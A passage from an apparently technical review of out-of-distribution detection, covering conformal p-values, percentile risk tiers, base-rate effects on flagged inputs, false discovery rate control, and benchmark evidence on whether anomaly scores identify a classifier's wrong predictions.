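Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested the formula on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers, enough to measure a false alarm rate almost exactly. They divided the photographs into 53 reference sets of 10,000, used each set to place a cutoff at p ≤ 0.1, and counted how many of the remaining photographs, roughly 520,000, it flagged. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones. For sets this large, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. All the photographs came from one collection, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic under nearly ideal conditions but doesn't test new inputs from other sources.

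Chance variation in the reference set matters more when a developer combines many p-values to test whether a whole batch is normal. Fisher's method, a common way to do this, sums the logarithms of the p-values and assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values from one reference set are slightly dependent, because an unusually low set of reference scores makes all of them smaller. With n reference inputs, the correlation between any two p-values is only about 1/(n + 2), but its effect grows as more p-values are combined. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for a large batch with three times as many inputs as the reference set, a test designed to flag 5% of normal batches flags 20.5% on average, and at least 71.7% for the worst tenth of reference sets. They also give a corrected version of the test.

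### Guarantees that allow for an unlucky reference set

Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values, which limit the false alarm rate with high probability for an individual reference set, not only on average across reference sets. For a failure probability δ chosen by the developer, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set that the false alarm rate is at most α at every cutoff α simultaneously. If δ is 0.1, a developer has at least a 90% chance of drawing a reference set for which this bound holds at every cutoff.

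The method enlarges each ordinary p-value. Because the true false alarm rates behave like sorted random numbers between 0 and 1, the developer can calculate upper limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each of the n sorted numbers stays below its own limit. The developer replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

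There are several ways to compute the list of limits, and the choice matters most for small p-values. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, a general bound, adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.039 in this example, so no p-value could be as low as 0.01 and the high tier would always be empty. The list that Bates and colleagues used for the figures above makes much smaller changes to low p-values, where the cutoffs are.

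The stronger guarantee still makes the tiers less sensitive. In the running example, the input's p-value would rise from 0.013 to about 0.021, which keeps it in the medium tier. But an input would enter the high tier only if at most three reference scores were at or above its own, compared with nine under the ordinary p-value. The high tier would contain 0.4% of normal inputs on average instead of 1%, and would miss some unusual inputs that the ordinary p-value catches.

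#### Conformal false positive rates and AUROC

The same correction applies to published test results. When researchers report that a detector flags 5% of normal images, that figure is an estimate from a finite test set, and the true rate may be higher. Novello and colleagues call the corrected rate the conformal false positive rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is an upper limit on the true rate at all cutoffs at once. Their conformal AUROC is the area under the curve of the detection rate plotted against this corrected rate.

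Recalculating the scores of 18 detectors on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image tests, with δ = 0.01 lowered their AUROC by about 0.8 to 2 percentage points. For a nearest-neighbour detector trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on the OOD images most like its training data. The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets, because many of its test sets are small.

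Novello and colleagues point out that new methods often beat the previous best by a fraction of a percentage point, which is less than the correction. However, the correction lowers every detector's AUROC by a similar amount, so their ranking mostly stays the same. It limits how far one detector's AUROC may be overstated, but doesn't test whether one detector is better than another. It also covers only the normal inputs. The detection rate still comes directly from the OOD images in the test, with no allowance for a small sample or other kinds of OOD input.

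### How many reference inputs a tier needs

With n reference inputs, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A tier that starts at the 95th percentile therefore needs at least 19 reference inputs, one at the 99th needs 99, and one at the 99.9th needs 999. With fewer, the tier is always empty. Plain percentile ranks would fill it, but with more normal inputs than the tier's label implies, as in the example with 50 reference scores.

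Smoothing is another way around the limit. Hennhöfer and colleagues include an option that fits a smooth curve to the reference scores and uses it to compute p-values, which can then be arbitrarily small. They warn that these p-values have no finite-sample guarantee. The smallest ones depend on the shape of the curve beyond the highest reference score, where there are no data.

The minimum number of reference inputs is also a poor target. With 99 reference inputs, the 99th percentile cutoff is the highest reference score, and there is a 5% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 3%. When the cutoff is the highest reference score, a developer needs n reference inputs to be 95% sure that the rate is at most α, where n is large enough that (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 59 inputs for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. This is why *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration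 and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* says that 150 normal images cannot support a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The lowest rate they can support at that confidence is about 2%.

More data allow a less extreme cutoff. With 1,000 reference inputs, a developer can be 95% sure of flagging at most 1% of normal inputs by flagging only those that score above the fifth-highest reference score. The ordinary p-value uses the tenth-highest. The 95% guarantee applies to one cutoff chosen in advance, so it allows a less extreme cutoff than calibration-conditional p-values, whose guarantee covers all cutoffs together.

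*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* notes that the size of the reference set is a much tighter constraint when anomalies are rare, because keeping the share of false alarms among flagged inputs low then requires very small p-values.

In practice, how far the false alarm rate can exceed the intended rate depends mainly on ℓ, which is roughly the number of reference scores beyond the cutoff. When ℓ is 1, one reference set in twenty gives a false alarm rate more than about three times the intended rate. That factor falls to about 1.6 when ℓ is 10 and about 1.2 when ℓ is 100. The table shows the false alarm rate that one reference set in twenty exceeds, for ordinary conformal p-values without ties.

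| Reference inputs | 95th percentile (intended 5%) | 99th percentile (intended 1%) | 99.9th percentile (intended 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.1% | tier always empty | tier always empty |
| 100 | 8.9% | 3.0% | tier always empty |
| 300 | 7.2% | 2.1% | tier always empty |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.16% |

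## How many of the flagged inputs are really anomalous

A cutoff at the 99th percentile puts about 1% of normal inputs in the high tier. Someone looking at an input in that tier wants to know how likely it is to be OOD. That also depends on how common OOD inputs are and what fraction of them the score places in the high tier, and the percentile doesn't determine either of these.

### The odds within a tier

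Let π be the base rate, the share of all inputs that are OOD. A share π · P(tier | OOD) of all inputs is OOD and in a given tier, and a share (1 − π) · P(tier | normal) is normal and in that tier. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(OOD | tier) / P(normal | tier) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(tier | OOD) / P(tier | normal)]

The first factor is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction of OOD inputs that land in the tier divided by the fraction of normal inputs that do. The cutoffs fix only the fraction for normal inputs, which is 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 for the low, medium and high tiers of the running example.

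Suppose the system scores 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and the score places 20% of the OOD inputs in the low tier, 30% in the medium tier and 50% in the high tier:

| Tier | Normal inputs | OOD inputs | All inputs | Share that is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,405 | 20 | 9,425 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 396 | 30 | 426 | 7% |
| High | 99 | 50 | 149 | 34% |

For the high tier, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds that an input in the tier is OOD are about 1 to 2. About two thirds of the inputs labelled "high" are therefore normal, although only 1% of normal inputs get that label. The tier is still useful, because a reviewer finds about one OOD input in every three checks there, compared with one in 100 when checking at random.

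The 20/30/50 split is an assumption and would change with the kind of OOD input. When the score can hardly separate OOD inputs from normal ones, as with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 in every tier, so knowing the tier hardly changes the odds that an input is OOD.

### The same label at different base rates

With the same cutoffs and the same 20/30/50 split, the share of OOD inputs in each tier changes a great deal with the base rate:

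| Base rate | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | 34% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 45% | 85% |

An input labelled "medium" where 10% of inputs are OOD is more likely to be OOD than one labelled "high" where 1% are.

A better score helps only up to a point. At a base rate of 0.1%, a perfect score would put all 10 OOD inputs in the high tier, but along with about 100 normal inputs, so only 9% of the tier would be OOD. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states the general rule that most flagged cases are innocent when the base rate is far below the false alarm rate. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false alarm rates of around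 1 in 100, the same rate as a 99th percentile cutoff.

It is rarely possible to measure this effect on real data, because nobody knows which flagged items are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could. Their detector scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves, in order to find the times of major economic announcements, and official calendars show which detections are real. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates:

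| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | False share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting days | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

A developer who had tested the detector only on the first two sets would have expected about 95% of its detections on the third set to be real, but only 18% were. Testing on the first set could not have revealed this problem, because every candidate in it was real and the detector could not raise a false alarm. Huang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict 17.7% for the third set, but they needed that set's own base rate and detection rate to do so. The detection rate also varied, from 90% on the Federal Reserve dates to about 66% on the third set, so a developer can't safely assume it will stay the same in a new setting.

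The number of inputs in each tier gives a rough estimate of the base rate without labels. Bates and colleagues use a formula by the statistician John Storey for the share of m inputs that are normal:

estimated normal share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

The method assumes that almost all inputs with large p-values are normal, and that a share 1 − λ of normal inputs should have p-values above λ. With λ = 0.05, the inputs above λ are the 9,425 in the low tier, and the estimated share of normal inputs is 9,426/9,500, or 99.2%. That implies a base rate of 0.8%, slightly below the true 1% because the formula counts the 20 OOD inputs in the low tier as normal. However, with 999 reference scores, random variation in the reference set alone typically shifts this estimate by about 0.7 percentage points, so a developer could hardly tell a base rate of 1% from zero.

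### Controlling the share of false alarms

Instead of fixing the share of normal inputs that it flags, a system can aim to limit the share of flagged inputs that are normal. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate (FDR), which Hennhöfer and colleagues describe as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m inputs and a target rate q:

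1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with the limit kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

The procedure limits false alarms by estimating their share of the flagged inputs. Of m inputs, at most about mt normal ones should have a p-value of t or less. If k inputs have p-values that small, the estimated share of false alarms among them is mt/k. The procedure flags as many inputs as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q.

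Take a batch of ten inputs and a target of 10%, so that the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

| k | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.05 | no |

The other five p-values are 0.24 or more, well above their limits. The largest k that passes is 4, so the procedure flags four inputs, including the third, even though its p-value is above its limit. In the running example, one of the four is in the high tier and three are in the medium tier.

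#### Why the cutoff can't be a tier boundary

Adding 90 ordinary inputs to the batch, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, shrinks the limits to steps of 0.001. No p-value is then within its limit, so the procedure flags nothing. The original four inputs lose their flags even though their scores and percentiles haven't changed. A tier boundary has to stay fixed for a label to mean the same thing from day to day, so this cutoff can't serve as one.

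The procedure also can't flag any input until the whole batch has arrived. Other versions handle inputs one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions flag fewer inputs because they can't use later p-values.

In the example with 10,000 inputs and a 1% base rate, a 10% target would produce no flags. The smallest possible p-value with 999 reference scores is 0.001, and at least 100 inputs would need that value before any could pass. Even if all 50 OOD inputs in the high tier scored above every reference input, only about 10 normal inputs would do the same, making about 60 in total. With 9,999 reference scores, ten inputs at the smallest p-value would be enough. The same estimate applied to the whole high tier gives 10,000 × 0.01/149, or 67% false alarms, close to the true 66%.

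#### The shared reference set

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values. Conformal p-values from one reference set are slightly dependent, which makes Fisher's method invalid, but Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short version of the argument. If we add the score of one normal input, A, to the reference scores, exchangeability makes A equally likely to hold any rank in the enlarged set, whatever the ranks of the other new inputs against that set. With those other ranks fixed, we get the actual p-value of another input, B, by removing A, which lowers B's count by one if A scored at least as high as B. A higher score for A therefore gives A a smaller p-value and either lowers B's or leaves it unchanged. The p-values tend to rise and fall together, and earlier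 work had shown that the procedure still controls the FDR under this kind of dependence. If a share π₀ of the batch is normal, the FDR is at most π₀q.

In a batch that is 90% normal, a target of 20% therefore limits the FDR to 18%. Bates and colleagues also proved that the FDR stays at or below q if a developer uses up this slack by dividing q by Storey's estimate of the normal share. Both limits hold on average over reference sets and batches. The researchers tested the version with Storey's correction on seven public datasets, with a target of 20% and test batches in which 10% of the inputs were outliers. They repeated the test with many random choices of training and reference data. Power is the share of outliers that the procedure flagged.

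| Dataset | Average FDR | FDR exceeded in one choice of data in ten | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% |

The average FDR was below or very close to the target in every case, while power ranged from nearly 100% to zero. Calibration-conditional p-values, which guard against an unlucky reference set, brought the figures in the third column down to about 20% or less. They sometimes greatly reduced power, as on Digits, where the average fell from 41.7% to 9.6%.

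Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate nonconform, their Python package for conformal anomaly detection, on Shuttle, the easiest of these datasets. They use an isolation forest, which scores an input by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest, with 1,000 reference inputs and a target FDR of 20%. The measured FDR was 18% and the power was 99%. This single run confirms that the software works as intended. The ALOI row is a better guide to what happens when the score doesn't suit the anomalies, because Bates and colleagues also used an isolation forest there.

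Even when the FDR is on target, the share of false flags in a single batch can exceed it. Araz and Spannowsky simulated a search of 200 regions of particle-collision data, ten of which contained a signal, with a target of 10%. In the batch they show, the procedure flagged all ten and two others, so 17% of its flags were false. Over 2,000 repeats, the average stayed at or below the target. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) offers bounds on the false share itself instead of its average. *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that the FDR can exceed its target in finite samples if a developer reweights the reference scores to allow for a changed mix of inputs.

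### Looking in many places

An extreme percentile is weaker evidence when someone has picked it out from many. If m independent inputs are all normal, the chance that at least one has a p-value of α or less is about

1 − (1 − α)^m

If 1% of normal inputs fall in the high tier (α = 0.01), the chance that at least one of 100 normal inputs lands there is 63%. With 500 inputs a day, the chance is over 99%, so a team that reviews each day's most unusual case will almost always find that it is in the high tier, even when nothing is wrong.

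Physicists searching for a new particle examine many mass ranges for an excess of unusual collisions. The more ranges they examine, the more likely they are to find an excess produced by ordinary collisions, which is called the look-elsewhere effect. Araz and Spannowsky note that in a search of 200 regions with a 5% cutoff, about ten will pass by chance. They also simulated a scan of 60 overlapping ranges in which the strongest excess had a p-value of about 0.0005. Using an approximate upper bound, they put the chance that ordinary collisions would produce an excess this large somewhere in the 60 ranges at about 0.06. Multiplying 0.0005 by 60 gives 0.03.

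The right correction depends on what the user will do next. Araz and Spannowsky recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for making a shortlist of separate candidates. When the search is for one particle, they instead correct the significance of the strongest excess to account for the whole scan, because a real signal can spread over several neighbouring ranges and would then appear on the shortlist several times.

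### Percentiles as a review workload

A developer might reply that the tiers are meant to match the number of flagged inputs to what the team can check each day, not to give the probability of an anomaly. Germano and Campelo (2026), in *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, justify their cutoff this way. They score 22,605 bus trips in a Brazilian city by how badly a neural network reconstructs each trip's data, and flag the top 5%. They have no true labels from which to estimate an anomaly rate, and call the 5% an "inspection budget" of about 57 alerts a day. Similarly, *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) has every detector alert on the top 1% of its scores, so that differences in alert volume don't distort the comparison between detectors.

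This is a sound use of a percentile, but a cutoff taken from normal reference data doesn't fix the workload. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the high tier holds about 105 inputs at a base rate of 0.1%, 149 at 1% and 590 at 10%. The team gets more work when anomalies are more common, which may be desirable but requires spare capacity. A team can be overloaded even when its capacity exceeds the average workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud-review policy that sent an average of 46% of cases in one dataset to human reviewers. A team able to review 50% would have exceeded its capacity in 40.8% of the simulated periods.

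Ranking within a batch fixes the number of alerts, but they may go to the wrong inputs. On 22 March, the Niterói bus feed recorded about 66,000 GPS readings, compared with roughly half a million on other Sundays. The pooled 95th percentile flagged only 5.7% of that day's trips, because the model always reconstructs a few bus lines badly and those lines use up the alerts. When Germano and Campelo rescaled the scores within each line and applied a fixed cutoff, they flagged 29.3% of that day's trips. That rule raised the overall share of flagged trips only to 6.1%, but on 22 March it would have produced about 306 alerts, more than five times the daily budget.

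The score must also relate to what the reviewers are looking for. In Niterói, it ranked delayed trips above punctual ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.505), so inspecting the top 5% would be a poor way to find late buses. Two networks each flagged 1,131 trips but had only 705 in common, so switching from one to the other would change more than a third of the cases without changing the workload.

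*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that when the budget is limited, detections beyond it have no practical effect. This is a reason to judge a detector by the inputs it ranks highest, but the remaining inputs shouldn't be called "low risk" just because staff don't have time to check them.

A list of flagged inputs can consist almost entirely of real anomalies and still miss important ones. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in a company's accounts, making up about 1.5% of some 280,000 entries. Three detectors each averaged 98 anomalies in their top 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of these were of one kind, postings to an account the company had never used before. A nearest-neighbour detector found only about a third as many anomalies but covered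 several kinds, which may suit an auditor better. On a public set of synthetic accounts with eight kinds of anomaly, feeding reviewers' findings back into a detector raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

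## Benchmark experiments on whether unusual inputs get wrong predictions

A model can make a correct prediction on an unusual input. Benchmark experiments can measure how often unusual inputs get wrong predictions, because the experimenters know each input's source and correct label. Unusual inputs clearly get worse predictions in some of these experiments, but in others the anomaly score is no better than chance at picking out errors.

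### The errors a small tier can hold

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of in-distribution inputs, and the medium and high tiers together contain 5% of those inputs. Even if every prediction in these two tiers is wrong, they account for only half of the errors. The rest are in the low tier, so its error rate is at least

(0.10 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 5.3%

If a model has an overall error rate e and an anomaly score flags a share f of its inputs, the error rate among the unflagged inputs is at least (e − f)/(1 − f) whenever e is larger than f, however good the score is. A realistic score will fall well short of this limit. For example, if the overall error rate is 10%, the score flags 5% of inputs, and 30% of the flagged predictions are wrong, the error rate among the unflagged inputs is still 8.9%.

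Less accurate models have a higher minimum share of wrong predictions in the low tier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports an accuracy of 76.19% on ImageNet for the standard version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, at least 19.8% of the predictions in its low tier would be wrong. A very accurate model instead has a limit on how many flagged predictions can be wrong. If only 1% of all predictions are wrong, at least four fifths of the predictions in a flagged tier of 5% must be right.

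### Ambiguous inputs and easy unusual ones

*Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) sorts predictions by the model's confidence and by how atypical the input is. One example is a picture that could be labelled either "hog" or "comic book". It resembles the training data, so a distance score would put it in the low-risk tier, but the model can easily choose the wrong label. Another example is a picture of a toy hog, which is unlike the training images although the model is confident about it, so the distance alone doesn't show whether the answer is right.

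An unusual input can be easier to classify than an ordinary one. Suppose x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the correct label is "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The best guess is "yes" when x is positive and "no" when it is negative. At x = 0.5, an ordinary value, this guess is right 62% of the time. At x = 3 it is right 95% of the time, although only 0.3% of inputs are that far from the mean. A tier system that used distance from the mean as its score would label x = 3 "high risk" and x = 0.5 "low risk", even though errors are more common at x = 0.5. This happens because most inputs are close to the boundary between the two labels.

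By contrast, output scores, such as one minus the highest class probability, can be high for ambiguous inputs. Li and colleagues looked at ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several labels. The networks were much more uncertain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, and uncertainty separated them from photographs of foreign classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. That is poor OOD detection, but high uncertainty on ambiguous photographs could help find wrong predictions, since a network has more ways to choose the wrong label when several are plausible.

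### Detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors

OOD detection means separating foreign inputs from normal ones, while failure detection means separating wrong predictions from right ones. Researchers often use AUROC for both, so a reader has to check which of the two a published figure measures. (Neither is the same as reproducibility, which concerns whether a score stays put when the reference data change.)

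Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticised researchers who say that their scores detect a classifier's failures but test only whether the scores detect foreign images. In their example, a classifier that tells apes from bears may correctly recognise an ape of a breed missing from its training data, and whether that picture counts as foreign is debatable. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary ape for a bear, the usual test still rewards a detector for accepting the picture, because the picture is normal.

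Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared scores by the errors that remain after filtering. Their measure, AURC, is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible cutoffs. The table gives their results for a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-100 (a collection of small photographs).

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
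| New kinds of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images, such as blurred ones | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The other datasets show a similar pattern. Plain confidence left fewer errors than the Mahalanobis score in all 12 tests where every image belonged to a known class. The Mahalanobis score did better in eight of the 11 tests with new classes. In all 11, the researchers had removed the normal images that the classifier got wrong, so every remaining error was an image from a new class, and failure detection was the same task as OOD detection.

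Confidence also separates right from wrong predictions better when the software stores it precisely. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 82% of the transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1, which left those predictions tied. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. A developer who converts rounded confidences to percentiles would lose the same information.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasounds. They included no foreign images. Several of the scores came from methods that had done well at OOD detection, such as averaging the predictions of several networks, but none was consistently better at finding errors than the highest class probability. All of the scores found some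 errors, with an AUROC above 75% on every dataset.

One of the nine, TrustScore, divides the distance from an image to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. It worked well on some datasets but did much worse than plain confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less clearly separated in the network's feature space. When the features of two classes overlap, an image can be very close to training examples of the wrong class.

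Bernhardt and colleagues also simulated two models that make the same predictions and rank them in the same order by confidence, but one model's confidence scores are much too high. The calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both models had an AUROC of 0.82 for finding errors. Sorting by confidence percentile would put each prediction in the same tier for both models.

#### Rulers on skin photographs

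In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured both kinds of detection on the same images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then used images with these artefacts as the OOD inputs. A ruler doesn't change the diagnosis, so a prediction on an OOD image could be right or wrong. The table shows AUROC for two of the 16 scores they tested, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

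| Images and network | Confidence, finding artefacts | Confidence, finding errors | Mahalanobis, finding artefacts | Mahalanobis, finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 55.8% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Breast, VGG16 | 52.4% | 62.4% | 72.5% | 52.2% |

On the breast scans, the Mahalanobis score found most artefacts but was close to chance at finding wrong predictions. Confidence was better at finding wrong predictions, but still not good, and it was nearly useless for finding artefacts.

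The researchers then set a cutoff at a percentile of the scores on held-out, artefact-free images, much as a tier system does, and discarded the predictions that fell beyond it. With the Mahalanobis score, fewer images with artefacts remained, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than the full set, for both normal and OOD images. In those cases, a user who trusted only the "low risk" predictions would have relied on less accurate predictions than one who ignored the tiers.

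Filtering by confidence raised accuracy, but part of the gain was suspect. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the artefacts out of all 478 OOD images and reran the networks. Predictions that were right only with the artefact present made up a larger share of OOD predictions after the confidence cutoff than before it. Such a prediction counts as a success in a test of failure detection, but it may be wrong at a hospital where rulers appear on different kinds of lesion. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both the confidence and anomaly-score cutoffs, which raised accuracy and left fewer predictions that depended on an artefact, but discarded more predictions overall.

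#### Why one score rarely does both

Li and colleagues argue that a supervised classifier is unsuited to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because it learns only the features that distinguish its training classes. To test how much a better distance measure could help, they used labelled OOD images to choose the most useful directions in a network's feature space. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive.

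Li and colleagues also show that better OOD detection can come with worse predictions. In outlier exposure, developers train a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of foreign images. This improved detection on most of the foreign test sets. But on altered images of classes the network was trained to recognize, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than that of a network with ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to decide whether they want a model to reject unfamiliar inputs or make accurate predictions on them.

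In the largest recent comparison, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their ImageNet training. For three detectors, they report average AUROCs for separating correctly classified normal images from misclassified ones, and for separating OOD images from each of those two groups. The GRAM detector looks for unusual correlations among features in several layers of the network.

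| Score | Right against wrong predictions | Right predictions against OOD | Wrong predictions against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM is an excellent OOD detector but can't find errors among normal images. Tiers based on it would be very useful for judging whether an image is foreign, but almost useless for judging whether the prediction on a normal image is right. Confidence gives misclassified normal images a high anomaly score, which helps to find errors but makes those images hard to tell from foreign ones. The two aims conflict to some extent, because a score that ranks misclassified normal images as high as foreign ones can't also separate the two groups.

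No detector was best on all 56 networks. Several that did very well on the standard ResNet-50 did noticeably worse on networks trained with more modern methods. Networks with accuracy above the standard 76% were, if anything, slightly worse for OOD detection. A developer therefore can't choose a detector based on its published results on a different network, even one with the same architecture.

### Evidence that unusual inputs get worse predictions

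Some experiments support the idea behind risk tiers. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) accept a prediction only if enough ImageNet training images lie within a set distance of the input image. They measure distance using features from a separate network, so the classifier does not need to change.

Accuracy rose steadily as the share of accepted images fell. The summary score is the average gain in accuracy over acceptance rates from 10% to 100%, divided by the largest possible gain. The best combination of classifier and features scored 0.487 on the tuning data. On separate test images, one classifier with a baseline accuracy of 69.6% scored 0.449, which works out to an average accuracy of about 83% among accepted predictions.

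Two details limit what this result means for percentile tiers. The gain comes from rejecting a large share of the images, about 45% on average over the range. Rejecting 5% could raise that classifier's accuracy to 73.3% at most, even with a perfect anomaly score. The result also depended heavily on the features, and the best ones came from a large network trained on 142 million images. With features from a small network, MobileNet-V2, the same classifier reached only 0.194, or an average accuracy of about 75.5%. Kazanskii and Kasianov used labelled images to choose the number of neighbours and the distance, so their method also relies on labels.

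Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a procedure closer to a tier system. They scored how atypical each input was with a method much like the Mahalanobis score, then divided the inputs into equal-sized groups by percentile. Accuracy fell steadily and overconfidence rose from the most typical group to the most atypical. The same pattern appeared when the language model Alpaca 7B classified texts. For datasets in which some classes are rare, the researchers instead grouped examples by the rarity of their class. A system can't do this for a new input because it doesn't know the true class.

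The most useful finding for developers is that predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate than other predictions with similar confidence. The anomaly score therefore added information that confidence lacked, which supports using the two together. The researchers used the score to correct overstated confidences.

They also prove a theorem about overconfidence rather than errors. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution in many dimensions and the labels follow a logistic rule, as in the one-number example above. If the rule's coefficients are small and the training set is large enough, the fitted model is overconfident on average, and more so in each successively more atypical group of inputs. But overconfidence can grow with atypicality while the error rate falls, because atypical inputs tend to be farther from the boundary, where a classifier that knew the true rule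 would be right more often.

#### Summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studies models that write summaries and translations. A summariser trained on BBC articles sometimes produced only a sentence about image copyright when it was given articles from CNN.

The experiments compared perplexity with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under the model. The OOD score is a text's Mahalanobis distance from the features of the training texts minus its distance from the features of a broad collection of web text. A high score means the text is closer to general web text than to the training data.

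To combine the two, they convert each to a percentile rank and add the ranks:

combined score = PR(perplexity) + PR(OOD score), where PR(x) = 100 × (rank of x in the list) / N

The ranks put the two signals on a common scale. Each rank compares an example with the other N − 1 test examples, not with a fixed reference set of normal texts.

Human raters judged 100 summaries from each of four sources: the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit stories, and chat conversations. The table shows how well each signal predicted the ratings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

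| Signal | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| OOD score of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On BBC articles, the familiar source, the OOD score barely predicted summary quality. Across all four sources combined, it predicted quality better than perplexity did, probably because it separates the sources from one another. The summariser does worse on chats and Reddit stories than on news, and those texts also have higher OOD scores. Perplexity was weak on unfamiliar text instead, and its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on the chats alone.

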